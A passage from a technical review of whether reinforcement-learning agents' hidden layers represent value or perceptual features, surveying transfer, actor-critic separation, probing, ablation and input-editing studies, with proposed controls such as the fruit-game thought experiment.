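| Pong | Space Invaders | Different | +0.89 | +1.10 |
| Breakout | Pong | Different | +0.91 | −3.98 |
| Space Invaders | Pong | Different | −5.89 | −4.17 |

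Pre-training on another game improved DQN's score in five of the six cases and PPO's in one, as the researchers had predicted. But most of DQN's improvements were small compared with the variation in scores. For example, pre-training on Pong raised its average Breakout score from 4.15 to 4.90, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 1.4. Pre-training on Space Invaders had the largest effect on DQN, halving its Pong score from 11.78 to 5.89.

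The researchers attribute DQN's drop in score between these two games to the change in the direction of symmetry, but the direction also changed in three other cases, and DQN improved in all of them. PPO's score fell by a similar amount between the same two games, so the cause may be a difference between the games that has little to do with how DQN groups states. The researchers describe the link between symmetry and transfer as a correlation, and suggest testing it by training PPO with an extra loss term that makes it group equivalent states together.

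Even a clear advantage for DQN would not show that its features represent value. Value in Space Invaders depends on ships and bunkers, which don't exist in Pong, so a layer that kept only the value of each Space Invaders screen would help little in Pong. Features that detect and locate moving objects would be more useful.

### Separate networks for the actor and the critic

Splitting PPO into an actor network and a critic network allows a comparison within a single agent. Both networks learn from the same play, so differences in their data can't explain differences in their features. Raileanu and Fergus introduced such a split in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and reported that it helped the agent learn from less experience and perform better on new levels. They also found that, when PPO used one shared network, agents with less accurate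 value predictions tended to generalise better. Features suited to predicting value may therefore not always be good for choosing actions.

In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) define an optimal representation for the actor or critic as one that allows the lowest possible loss with the fewest distinct feature vectors. In their example, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line, accepting good ones and rejecting defective ones. The actor needs only two feature vectors, one for "accept" and one for "reject". The critic needs a different vector for each possible value. An agent that judges every part correctly earns the same reward for each one, so the value depends on how many parts are left. The number of parts left doesn't show whether the current part is defective, so the critic's optimal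 representation is useless for choosing the action.

Real networks may not reach these ideals, so Garcin and colleagues measured what the features of trained agents contained. They used the 16 Procgen games, with 200 training levels per game. They measured mutual information, or how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about another quantity. For value, that quantity was the discounted reward the agent went on to collect, not the network's own predictions. The table shows how the information in PPO's features changed when they replaced a shared network with separate ones.

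| Information about | Actor, compared with shared network | Critic, compared with shared network |
|---|---|---|
| Value | +37% | +41% |
| Which training level the state comes from | −20% | +35% |
| Which action led from one state to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether one state directly follows another | −96% | +324% |

The critic's features contained only about 3% more information about value than the actor's, although the critic's only task was to predict value. But they contained about 70% more information about the level and roughly 100 times as much about whether one state followed another.

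Surprisingly, the actor's information about value rose even though separation removed the value loss from its network. Garcin and colleagues tested whether the actor had become better at extracting value from the screen or the screens it encountered contained more information about value. They compared the information in the features with that available in the observations. The shared network captured 89.3% of the available information about value and the separate actor 90.1%, a difference well within the measurement error. The actor was therefore no better at extracting value, and the extra information came from the screens it encountered.

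PPO uses the critic's predictions to estimate whether each action turned out better or worse than expected, so the critic affects the policy and therefore which states the agent visits. This problem applies generally to comparisons of objectives, because features can change when the states do, even if the network extracts information in the same way as before. Researchers can reduce the problem by running every network on one fixed set of states.

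### The critic's information about levels

Procgen levels differ in scenery, but also in layout and the starting positions of objects. The critic captured 88.4% of the available information about level identity, compared with 52.3% for the actor. If the critic grouped states only by value, two states with the same value would have the same features even if they came from different levels, so the features would contain information about the level only to the extent that the value did.

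Garcin and colleagues argue that a critic benefits from retaining this information. The best action often depends on what is nearby, such as a gap the agent has to jump over, while value depends on everything that could happen in the rest of the level, including parts not yet on screen. If the critic recognises a training level from its background, it can use what happened there before to predict how much reward remains, even though the background would be a nuisance variable for the actor.

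A network trained purely on value can keep more visual detail than one trained to act, because the detail helps it predict value. This makes it harder to classify what the network represents as either value or perceptual features. The same detail can lead to wrong predictions in a new level that happens to resemble an old one. Garcin and colleagues prove that the amount of information the actor holds about which level it is in sets an upper limit on how much worse the agent can perform on new levels than on its training levels.

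Part of the difference may come from the amount of training. In these experiments, the separate critic went through each batch of data nine times, the shared network three times and the separate actor once. Extra passes give a network more opportunity to memorise levels. In a related algorithm, Garcin and colleagues found that additional updates were the main reason the actor's information about levels increased. They report that the actor and critic also specialised when trained on simulated robots, where each made one pass. Training a PPO agent in Procgen with equal numbers of passes for the actor and critic would show how much of the 70% gap comes from the objective.

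The large increase in information about succession can also be interpreted in more than one way. A critic organised by value would place successive states close together because they usually have similar values, but a critic that tracked slow changes in the scene or progress through the level would also do this.

### Learning the same images without value

If value learning has a distinctive effect on features, networks trained on the same images without rewards should not show it. Lindsay, Merel and colleagues (2021) compared eight convolutional networks with the same architecture in *Divergent representations of ethological visual inputs*. All were trained on images from a simulated animal's point of view. One learned to guide behaviour through reinforcement learning. The others either learned to predict task-related quantities from labelled images or learned to represent the images through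 one of three unsupervised methods.

Representational similarity analysis showed that the reinforcement learning network differed most from the rest, so learning from reward did change the features. The network's activity was sparse, with few units active at a time. It also varied in many dimensions, and individual images produced very different patterns. A layer organised by value would give similar patterns to the many images that share a value, so the change does not look like grouping by value. Lindsay and colleagues suggest that these features may help the agent pursue long-term goals, which could require much more information than value alone.

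Features can group by action even when training uses no reward. Qi, Yin and Yang (2024), in *Control-Oriented Clustering of Visual Latent Representation*, used behaviour cloning to train an image network to copy an expert's actions in Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has four possible actions. As training progressed, the features of images with the same action came to vary very little compared with the distances between the average features for different actions.

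Neural collapse is a pattern, first observed in image classifiers, in which features gather around one point per category. A cloned controller with four actions is in effect a classifier with four categories. If its features gather around four points, two screens that need the same action have nearly the same features even if one leads to a safe landing and the other to a crash. The features then retain little information about value beyond what the action reveals.

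The result was different when the actions were continuous. Qi and colleagues trained controllers to push a T-shaped block into position and to stack one block on another. The features did not cluster when the researchers sorted the images by similar actions, but did when they sorted them into eight groups by where the target lay relative to the block and which way the block had to turn. Relative position and angle are state variables, so even a network that only learns to copy actions can organise its features around them. In these controllers, a further network turned the visual features into actions, so the visual layers didn't have to group states by action.

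### Training features to follow value

Several methods add a loss that makes states with similar value or similar futures have similar features. If such a loss helps, it may mean that ordinary value learning doesn't produce this arrangement by itself, depending on what the loss adds and what the researchers compare it with.

*Return-Based Contrastive Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) starts from a rule for merging state-action pairs. The rule divides the range of possible returns, the discounted totals of future reward, into K equal intervals, and merges pairs that have the same probability of landing in each interval. The paper proves that the merged pairs still determine Q, the average return, to within the width of one interval. If returns range from 0 to 10 and K is 20, the error is at most 0.5. The rule preserves more than Q because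 it can also separate pairs with the same average return, such as one with a guaranteed return of 5 and one with an even chance of 0 or 10.

The practical method trains the network to tell whether two state-action pairs have similar returns. It improved scores on Atari games and robot-control tasks when the agents had little data. Liu and colleagues argue that plain value learning may give two pairs similar Q-values but very different features, which agrees with the readout argument. They also examined features learned with and without the extra loss, and concluded that good networks place pairs with similar returns close together and that the loss strengthens this tendency. This suggests that value learning alone may already produce some of this clustering.

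In Atari games, however, the method takes its examples of similar returns from a single stretch of play between two rewards. Two states from the same stretch usually look alike and are close in time, while the contrasting examples come from anywhere in the agent's experience. The loss may therefore partly teach the network which states occur close together in time. A control could pair states that are equally close in time but lie on opposite sides of a reward.

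Garcin and colleagues tested MICo, a loss that makes distances between features reflect differences in value, on separate actor and critic networks. With MICo, the features in PPO's actor captured 98.6% of the available information about value, up from 90.1%. They also captured more of the information about levels (84.7%, up from 52.3%) and less of the information about actions (87.5%, down from 99.9%). Applying MICo to actors generally made performance worse. In PPO's critic, the share of value information rose from 93.7% to 100%, and the share of level information stayed at about 90%. Even a loss designed to arrange features by value did not remove the information about levels, perhaps because value differs between levels.

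A recent method, SAVGO, imposes value similarity more explicitly. Orfanoudakis and Vergara (2026), in *SAVGO*, train a separate network to give each state-action pair a vector whose direction reflects its value. For two pairs i and j, the target for the cosine of the angle between their vectors is

Y = 1 − 2Δ^λ, where Δ = |Qᵢ − Qⱼ| / β, capped at 1

β sets the scale of value differences, and λ controls how strongly small differences count. With λ = 1 and β = 10, pairs with equal Q should point in the same direction, pairs whose Q differs by 5 should be at right angles, and pairs whose Q differs by 10 or more should point in opposite directions. When the agent updates its policy, it averages the values of several possible actions, giving more weight to those whose vectors are close to that of its current choice.

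SAVGO reached an average score of 7,687 on a simulated humanoid, compared with 6,330 for the best competing method, though on the HalfCheetah task it scored 10,545 against 12,114. To test whether the value-based arrangement mattered, Orfanoudakis and Vergara froze the separate network so that it could not learn that arrangement. The humanoid score fell to 6,241, which shows that the learned arrangement helps SAVGO's policy updates. The experiment doesn't test whether the critic's own hidden layers already had a similar arrangement, because the policy updates did not use those layers to measure similarity. The inputs were also compact descriptions of the robot's state, so they contained no irrelevant scenery for the network to filter out.

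If adding a similarity loss improves an agent's score, that is weak evidence that value similarity does not arise without it, because the loss may instead produce the arrangement earlier in training, make it stronger or apply it to a new network. Measuring the same layer with and without the loss gives more direct evidence. In a small gridworld studied by Albers and colleagues, some networks separated states by an irrelevant feature until a similarity loss removed the separation, but others came to arrange states by value without one. How far value learning arranges features by value therefore seems to depend on the network and its input.

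### Changing only the reward

The cleanest way to change value is to change only which events earn reward, keeping the images, network and learning algorithm the same. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Prasad, 2026) comes close to this design. It uses rewards to imitate psychological disorders in PPO agents that move around small grids. For example, agents in the "checking" condition earn a bonus for returning to a checkpoint. Agents lose reward when threats are in view in the "anxiety" condition, and when threats are out of view in the "mania" condition.

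Prasad ran one fixed set of observations through the trained networks and compared their features using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which has a maximum score of 1. The checking agent scored 0.56 against an agent trained without the extra reward terms, the mania agent 0.75 and the anxiety agent 0.87. Interpreting these scores also requires the CKA between agents trained on the same reward from different random initial weights. If that were 0.6, a score of 0.56 would show little effect of reward, but if it were 0.95, even 0.87 could be meaningful.

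The extra rewards also changed behaviour, often drastically. A standard PPO agent chose a valuable goal beside a lava-lined corridor 73% of the time, and the strongest anxiety penalty reduced this to zero. Prasad concludes that the rewards changed what the critic represents, but the critic shared the analysed layers with the actor. The features might have changed because the agents valued states differently, chose different actions or visited different places. The observations were also symbolic grids rather than ordinary images. Prasad later trained agents on images from a three-dimensional environment, changing only the reward. This altered their behaviour in two of three conditions, but the CKA figures come from the grid agents.

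Tang and Munos trained agents to predict value for many randomly generated rewards and found that this helped the agents learn useful features, both in small problems and in Atari games. Because random rewards carry no information about the real task, the benefit probably comes from structure that many value functions share, such as which states lead to which. Some features that support value prediction may therefore stay much the same when the reward changes.

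Some changes of reward would not reveal whether features follow value. If every reward changes sign and the agent keeps the same policy, V becomes −V, but the difference in value between any two states stays the same size. A layer whose distances follow value could therefore keep exactly the same similarity matrix. Removing all rewards is also a poor control, because the features might almost stop changing, as Lyle, Rowland and colleagues point out for tasks with rare rewards.

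A small change to the fruit game would avoid these problems. Screens A, B and C are worth 2 and screen D is worth 1. If a gold fruit earned 4 points instead of 8, C would be worth 0.25 × 4 = 1. Its value would match D's instead of A's and B's, but the images, object positions and best actions would stay the same. A successful agent would behave the same way under either reward, so its data would hardly change. If a layer's distances follow value, C should move away from A and B and towards D. If they follow appearance, positions or actions, C's distances to the other screens should stay roughly the same. Training several agents on each version would show whether any movement was larger than the ordinary variation between runs.

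## Decoding value from hidden activity and intervening on it

Similarity matrices can miss value that a layer encodes along a direction with little variance. A linear probe can find such a direction, and an intervention can test whether the network relies on it.

### Fitting and scoring a probe

To fit a linear probe, a researcher records a layer's activity φ(s) in many states, along with a target v(s), such as the discounted reward that the agent went on to collect. The probe's prediction is w · φ(s) + b. Ridge regression, the usual method, chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise

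Σ (v(s) − w · φ(s) − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The second term keeps the weights small, so that a probe with hundreds of weights is less likely to fit noise. The researcher then scores the probe on states that it was not fitted to:

R² = 1 − Σ (v − prediction)² / Σ (v − mean of v)²

A perfect probe scores 1, always guessing the mean scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below 0.

A high R² has several possible explanations, and a value probe needs a control for each:

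| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Raw pixels | A linear model can already predict value from the image |
| Untrained network of the same design | The architecture is enough |
| Random projections | Any large set of random features is enough |
| Features learned without reward | Learning the regularities of images is enough |
| Comparisons within one task and time step | The probe relies on the task's identity or on elapsed time |

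### Robot policies that never trained on reward

Zhang and colleagues used most of these controls in their study of vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They collected 311,719 frames from 1,400 attempts at the simulated tasks in the LIBERO-Goal benchmark. Each frame's target was 0.99 raised to the number of steps left if the attempt succeeded, and 0 if it failed.

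The probes were tested on new attempts at the tasks used to fit them and, separately, on tasks left out of the fitting. The table gives R² for the best layer of each model.

| Features | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT (robot policy) | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| OpenVLA (robot policy) | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Pi0.5 (robot policy) | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| OpenVLA-v0.1 (robot policy) | 0.74 | 0.54 |
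| SmolVLA (robot policy) | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| DINOv2 (learned from images alone) | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP (learned to match images with text) | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random projections | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Pi0 (robot policy) | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Robot's own joint and gripper state | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Fraction of the attempt completed | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Task identity | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On new tasks, the best robot policies scored only 0.04 higher than DINOv2 and CLIP, which were trained without reward or robot control. Random projections reached 71% of Pi0.5's score. The comparison also slightly favours the policies, because each policy's score is the best from several layers. Pi0.5's best layer was in the vision encoder, which processes the image without the instruction.

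Zhang and colleagues see the similar scores across models as evidence that a value-like signal is widespread in such representations. A simpler explanation is that the image shows how close the robot is to success. If a plate has almost reached its target, any model that represents the plate's position provides much of the information a linear probe uses to predict value. Value can therefore be decodable because appearance predicts it. Similarly, in Space Invaders, the number of ships left on the screen helps predict future reward.

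A probe that had found a general signal for value should also work on new tasks. On another benchmark, RobotWin, probes on Pi0.5's vision features scored 0.87 on familiar tasks but −0.85 on new ones. On a third, CALVIN-D, OpenVLA's score fell from 0.30 to 0.04. These probes probably relied on visual signs of success specific to each task. Pi0's low scores on LIBERO-Goal show that value isn't always easy to decode from a robot policy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Pi0's features lost information about value as the model specialised in actions.

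The test that held task and time step fixed compared pairs of frames whose targets differed by at least 0.2. The main Pi0.5 probe ordered 94.2% of 4,605 such pairs correctly, compared with 50% when the labels were shuffled. Across ten runs with different layers and random seeds, accuracy ranged from 89.6% to 94.2%. Most successful attempts took fewer than 150 steps, so nearly all their frames had targets above 0.2. Many pairs may therefore have contained one frame from a success and one from a failure, and the two scenes could already have looked different. All the reported runs used Pi0.5 features, so repeating the test with DINOv2 and random projections would show how much of the accuracy comes from the image.

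Another of their tests held the image fixed and changed the instruction. This comes closer to separating value from appearance, because a robot about to put a bottle on a rack is no longer close to success if its task is to open a drawer. In 14,080 comparisons, a probe on Pi0.5's final language layer scored the original instruction higher only 53.7% of the time. It did so 91% of the time for the wine-rack task but 9% for opening the top drawer. With a different random seed, the average score was slightly lower for the original instruction than for the changed one. The instruction clearly affected the probe's output, but the original instruction did not consistently score higher, as it would if the probe were measuring value.

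### Choosing actions with the probe

Zhang and colleagues then used a probe to select Pi0.5's actions. At each decision point, they sampled 16 action sequences from the policy, simulated the first five actions of each, and applied the probe to the result. If any sequences completed the task in the simulation, they chose the successful one with the highest probe score. Otherwise, they put the probe score and simulator reward on a common scale and chose the sequence with the highest sum.

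| Task | Pi0.5's default action | Random choice among the 16 | Selection with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push plate | 26.7% | 33.7% | 44.3% |
| Wine rack | 35.7% | 36.0% | 44.0% |
| Open middle drawer | 38.7% | 37.3% | 39.3% |

The selector helped on two tasks and made almost no difference on the third. It took about twice as long as random choice and more than 20 times as long as the default policy.

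We can't credit all of the improvement to the probe, because the selector also used whether each simulated sequence had succeeded and how much reward it had earned, while random choice used neither. A fairer control would run the same simulations but replace the probe's score with a random number. Even if selection worked better with the probe's score, that would show only that an outside program can use the information the probe decodes, since the policy's hidden activity stayed the same.

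### State variables in Atari games

In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) provide the clearest baseline for decoding from Atari images. They used the source code of 22 games to find where the console's memory stores state variables such as the positions of objects, the score and the number of lives. They then trained linear classifiers to recover these variables from the features of several networks. All the networks used the convolutional design of the 2013 DQN, adapted to larger frames, but none of them learned from reward.

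The table gives F1 scores, which combine how often a classifier's answers are right with how many of the true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. ST-DIM, the method Anand and colleagues introduced, learns to match parts of one frame with the frame that follows.

| | Most common answer | Untrained network | Autoencoder | ST-DIM | Network trained on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 22 games | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
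| Small objects, all games | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Pong | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Space Invaders | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

On average, a network with random weights did slightly better than a trained autoencoder. It did well on displays such as scores and clocks, with an F1 of 0.58, but poorly on small objects such as balls and missiles. An untrained network already provides quite a lot of information about the state in Space Invaders but little in Pong, so the right baseline for a value probe depends on the game. ST-DIM's results show that a network can learn to track the ball without reward, so finding the ball's position in a DQN would not show that it came from value learning.

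Raw pixels can be a strong baseline too. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two networks that had learned to predict future frames of Atari games. In Breakout, a linear probe on raw pixels recovered the paddle's position and the score with an R² above 0.99, so recovering them from the networks' features was no evidence of what the networks had learned. The ball's horizontal position was a more informative test, because probes recovered it with an R² of 0.85 from one network and 0.81 from the other but scored −1.31 on pixels. A score that far below zero suggests that the pixel probe overfitted, so a better-regularised one might narrow the gap.

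State variables can also account for much of what looks like value. *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning* (Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens, 2024) trained PPO agents to search for food in a three-dimensional world. In agents without memory that received their own satiety level as an input, satiety and the time until the next meal explained about three quarters of the variation in the critic's value estimates. A unit that encoded only satiety could therefore be mistaken for a value unit. A value probe should have to outperform a model that predicts value from the known state variables.

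Value is similarly hard to distinguish from position in *Arithmetic value representation for hierarchical behavior composition* (Makino, 2022). Makino trained actor-critic agents to move an object to the centre of an arena and examined the hidden units of their critics. The number of units whose activity matched Q increased with learning. Some were most active when the object was in the middle of the arena, where value was highest, but a unit that encoded closeness to the centre would behave the same way. Moving the reward zone would show which of the two these units encode. The agents' inputs were a few numbers instead of images, so the result also doesn't show whether value replaces visual detail.

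### How slow drift produces false value cells

Neuroscientists have been looking for value in individual cells for longer, and their work shows how easily a standard analysis can go wrong. Many studies have reported neurons in the striatum, a brain region involved in learning from reward, that represent the value of one particular action. In a typical experiment, an animal repeatedly chooses between two actions whose chances of reward stay fixed for a block of trials and then change. The researchers estimate the two action values on each trial and use regression to relate them to a neuron's firing. They classify the neuron as an action-value neuron if its firing is significantly related to exactly one of the two values.

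In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) applied this analysis to simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random, independently of the task. It classified 42% of them as action-value neurons, when about 10% would be expected by chance. When they paired real recordings with action values from unrelated simulated experiments, the analysis still classified 36% of cells in a monkey's motor cortex, 23% in the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats and 43% in the basal ganglia of rats as action-value neurons.

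The cause is that both quantities change slowly. Two slow series often happen to rise or fall together, but the significance test treats each trial as new evidence. For two unrelated series whose correlation with their own past fades at a constant rate, the effective number of independent observations is roughly

n × (1 − ρ₁ρ₂) / (1 + ρ₁ρ₂)

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are each series' correlation with itself one step later. If both are 0.99, then 1,000 successive frames of a game are worth only about ten independent ones. Chance correlations of 0.3 would be common, although the usual test would call anything above 0.06 significant. Longer recordings don't solve the problem. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein doubled the number of blocks, the share of false detections did not fall.

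One of their solutions is to compare how strongly a neuron's activity relates to values from its own session and to values from other sessions. This test reduced the share of apparent action-value neurons in earlier basal ganglia recordings from 32% to 3.6%. Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, replied with a larger set of recordings from rats and monkeys. They found that the test could be too strict, because sessions with similar reward schedules also have similar values. When they corrected for drift in several other ways, they still found significant action-value signals in every rat brain area they tested except one part of the striatum.

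A trained DQN has fixed weights and no memory beyond its four input frames, so its activity doesn't drift by itself as a neuron's can. But its input drifts as bricks disappear in Breakout or day turns to night in Enduro, and value also changes gradually. A unit that responds to the number of bricks could therefore correlate with value throughout an episode for reasons that have little to do with reward.

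Splitting frames randomly between the fitting and test sets makes this worse, because almost every test frame has a near-copy in the fitting set. Whole episodes should go into one set or the other. Even then, a unit that tracked elapsed time could predict value if every episode took a similar course. To check for this, a researcher can pair the activity from one episode with the values from the same time steps of another and see how far the probe's score falls. As in the brain recordings, this test is too strict if all the episodes have nearly the same values. Game researchers can also sample single states from thousands of episodes, which largely removes the problem of successive frames.

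A unit that encodes which action is best can also be mistaken for one that encodes value. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated neurons that encoded only the probability of choosing an action, in a learner that never computed values. The standard analysis classified 38% of them as action-value neurons. This can happen because choice probability is related to both action values, in opposite directions, but with noisy data only one relationship may reach significance. In a network, one can compare a unit's response to the sum of the Q-values, which reflects how good the situation is, with its response to their difference, which reflects which action is better. Shin and colleagues found both kinds of signal in most brain areas, often in the same neurons.

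### Switching off value units in language models

The most extensive attempt to test whether a network uses the value that a probe finds was made on language models. Xu and colleagues defined the value of a partly written answer as the probability that the model would reach the right solution. They trained a small two-layer probe to predict this value and called the hidden units with the largest weights in the probe "value neurons".

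Xu and colleagues switched off the top 1% of these units in a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning. The model's accuracy on mathematics problems, normally 75.2%, fell sharply. The table gives the results for each layer. As controls, they switched off the same number of units chosen at random, by a probe for the next word, by the size of the model's weights, or by Wanda, a method that ranks weights for pruning.

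| Layer | Value units off | Random | Next-word probe | Largest weights | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 61.6% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 75.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 75.0% | 73.4% |

The units are evidently important, but this doesn't show that they represent value, because switching off a unit that keeps track of the problem would also lower accuracy. To test whether the effect was specific, Xu and colleagues switched off the layer 2 units during other tasks. Accuracy on simpler mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 52.8%. On two tests of factual recall, it rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on the other. Xu and colleagues suggest that the units may be related specifically to reward. However, general damage could produce the same pattern, because reasoning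 problems usually need long answers in which errors can accumulate, and recalling a fact doesn't.

Xu and colleagues found one result that comes closer to measuring value. A unit in layer 5 of a larger model became more active when the model made unexpected progress and less active when it made a mistake. Switching off the top 20% of value units in earlier layers disrupted this pattern, while switching off random units had little effect. This suggests that later layers use information from the value units to track progress, though the evidence comes from the activity curves of a single unit.

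It is also unclear whether the units encode value or surface features of the question. Before the model had written anything, the value units ranked a solvable problem above an unsolvable one 67% of the time, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. Ranking by question length alone was right 62% of the time, and in one of the models it did better than the value units on both sets. Reward training probably did not create the units. At the 1% level, the units identified in the base model overlapped with those in the two models trained from it with reinforcement learning far more than chance would predict. Xu and colleagues say that probes trained on different sets of answers may also select different units, and leave this for future work.

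### Reading value and shifting it

Researchers can also shift value information, rather than remove it, and see whether behaviour changes to match. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Represented but Not Used*, with language models that moved through a five-by-five grid described in text. A move had a higher value if it left a shorter path to the goal, given the obstacles the model had already found. In 34% to 58% of states, depending on the model, a linear probe correctly identified the best move but the model preferred a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2% of states.

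The probe still worked when an obstacle forced a detour, so it did not simply use the direction of the goal. But Luo and colleagues also decoded the known part of the map from the hidden activity with very high accuracy, so the probe, rather than the agent, may have calculated value from the map. Training a linear probe on the map alone would test this.

Shifting hidden activity along the probe's weights had small and inconsistent effects on the models' choices. This doesn't prove that the models ignored value, because the best direction for reading a quantity can differ from the direction activity moves when that quantity changes. Suppose one unit's activity is value plus brightness, and a second unit's is brightness alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). But when only value changes, the activity moves along (1, 0). Shifting it along (1, −1)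 raises value but also lowers brightness.

Luo and colleagues therefore learned the second kind of direction. They compared activity in matched situations, such as the same grid with one square free or blocked, and fitted a matrix B that predicts the change in activity from the change in value:

Δh ≈ B Δv

Shifting activity by B Δv influenced the models' preferences more consistently, especially in later layers. Controls included random shifts of the same size and a version trained on shuffled pairs. In a simulated online shop, a controller that used the probe to decide when to apply such shifts raised one model's average reward from 0.358 to 0.452. In the grid, however, the pairs differed in an obstacle as well as in value, so the learned direction could represent "the square on the left is blocked" instead of value. Ruling that out would require pairs in which the same change in value has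 different causes.

### What a test on a game agent would require

No equivalent experiment on the value units of a DQN appears to have been published. The closest studies change something else:

- *How Do You Act?* (2020) switched off between 5% and 90% of the units in a layer of an agent's actor, not its critic.
- *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Adding learned directions to its hidden activity redirected its planned route, so the intervention was on plans and not on value.
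- *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) tested several probes in this way. Only the one for the direction in which boxes would move had a strong effect on actions, and most of the others had little.
- *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) did examine value estimates, but by altering the observed state instead of the hidden units.

In Zhang's study of Atari prediction networks, shifting hidden activity further along the probe directions for the ball and paddle changed the predicted frames more. However, large enough shifts in almost any direction would change the frames, and the measure did not show whether the predicted ball moved the right way.

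A successful intervention on a DQN's last hidden layer would prove little, because moving the activity along an action's readout weights must raise that action's Q-value. The test has to intervene on an earlier layer, and it has to distinguish value from whatever usually accompanies it. The fruit game can illustrate this second requirement.

Suppose a researcher uses a probe to find a direction for V in a convolutional layer. Screen A is worth 2 and screen D is worth 1, and left is the best move in both. If the researcher changes the activity for A so that its level along this direction matches the level for D, the predicted value of moving left should fall from 2 to about 1. The basket should still go left, and probes for the fruit's position should give the same outputs as before.

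The fruit is also further away in D, so the direction might encode distance instead of value. Screen C can distinguish these possibilities, because its fruit is as far away as D's but its value equals A's. If the direction encodes value, setting the activity along it in A to its level in C should change nothing. If it encodes distance, the predicted value should fall to about 1, and if it encodes the best action, the basket should turn right.

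Copying levels from real screens also helps keep the activity realistic. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) compares four ways of replacing a unit's activity in a language model: with zero, with its average, with its activity for a noisy input, or with its activity for another input. The paper's preferred method is the last, because every replacement is a pattern the network really produces. Combining part of one screen's activity with the rest of another's can still create an unusual mixture, so researchers should compare the effect with that of equally large changes in random directions and in the directions for position and best action. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the effects of steering depend heavily on the layer and the strength of the shift, so success at a single setting is weak evidence.

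A DQN doesn't need V to choose an action, so its behaviour alone is a poor measure of whether it uses V. The same is true of a trained PPO agent with separate actor and critic networks, which would act the same with its critic switched off. To test the role of V in learning, a researcher would have to intervene during training. In a DQN, for example, they could shift activity along the value direction in the older copy of the network that computes the training targets, and see whether the agent learns to seek or avoid the states whose values they changed.

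## Changing the input, and the case that features remain perceptual

Researchers can also edit what the agent sees instead of changing the network. Most of these experiments aim to test how well agents generalise, so they report scores far more often than hidden-layer activity. They are still relevant because an edit can separate appearance from value, which go together in ordinary play.

### Two kinds of edit

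Screen C of the fruit game has a blue sky, a gold fruit and a value of 2. Repainting the sky orange changes most of the image but not the value. Replacing the gold fruit with a plain one changes only a few pixels but halves the value to 1. The table shows how each edit would affect a layer organised purely by one of the candidates.

| Layer organised by | New sky, same value | Plain fruit, lower value |
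|---|---|---|
| Value | Activity stays the same | Activity changes |
| Overall appearance | Activity changes a lot | Activity barely changes |
| State variables | Activity stays the same | Activity changes, because the type of fruit matters |
| Best action | Activity stays the same | Activity stays the same |

These two edits can't separate value from state variables. That would take an edit that moves the objects without changing the value.

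Many experiments record only the network's outputs, which makes the first test weaker. A DQN's predictions could stay the same when the sky changes even if its features change a lot, because features can change in directions orthogonal to the readout vectors. Stable predictions are therefore poor evidence that the layer ignores appearance.

Determining the true value also takes care, because an edit can confuse the agent so that it collects less reward afterwards. This lowers the value of the agent's own policy, even though a better player would earn as much as before.

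Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, distinguish editing pixels from editing the game's state and letting the game draw the screen as usual. Pixel edits can create images that the game would never produce, and the network's response to them may reveal little about its response to real screens. Edits to the game state avoid this problem but can change more than the researcher intended. Moving the player, for example, may also put it closer to danger.

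### Edited boards in Amidar

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) examined both the value estimates and the hidden activity of a value-based agent. They rebuilt the Atari game Amidar so they could edit its state. The player moves around a grid of 88 line segments, scores the first time it crosses each one, and dies if it touches any of five enemies. The agent was a DQN with several later refinements, including separate streams for V and the advantages.

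Before a game began, the researchers made one of five changes. They removed one to four enemies, moved one enemy up to 20 steps along its path, added a line segment, filled in one to four segments as if the player had already crossed them, or moved the player's starting point.

In one example, filling in a single segment cut the agent's reward to about a tenth, even though it left the player slightly closer to finishing the level. On boards with filled segments or a new starting point, the agent mostly stood still and often died without crossing a single segment. These boards were still playable, since agents trained on them earned 77% and 90% of what the original agent earned on the normal board.

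On the normal board, the agent's value estimates had small errors in both directions. On the edited boards they were consistently too high, and the errors were largest where the agent earned least. These errors don't necessarily mean that the network fails to represent value, because the researchers compared the estimates with the reward that this agent went on to collect. Suppose the network predicts 10 on both boards, and the agent earns 10 on the normal board and 1 on the edited one. The error rises from 0 to 9 although the prediction has not changed, and 10 may be about right for an agent that plays the edited board well. Comparing the predictions with the rewards of an agent trained on the edited boards could test this.

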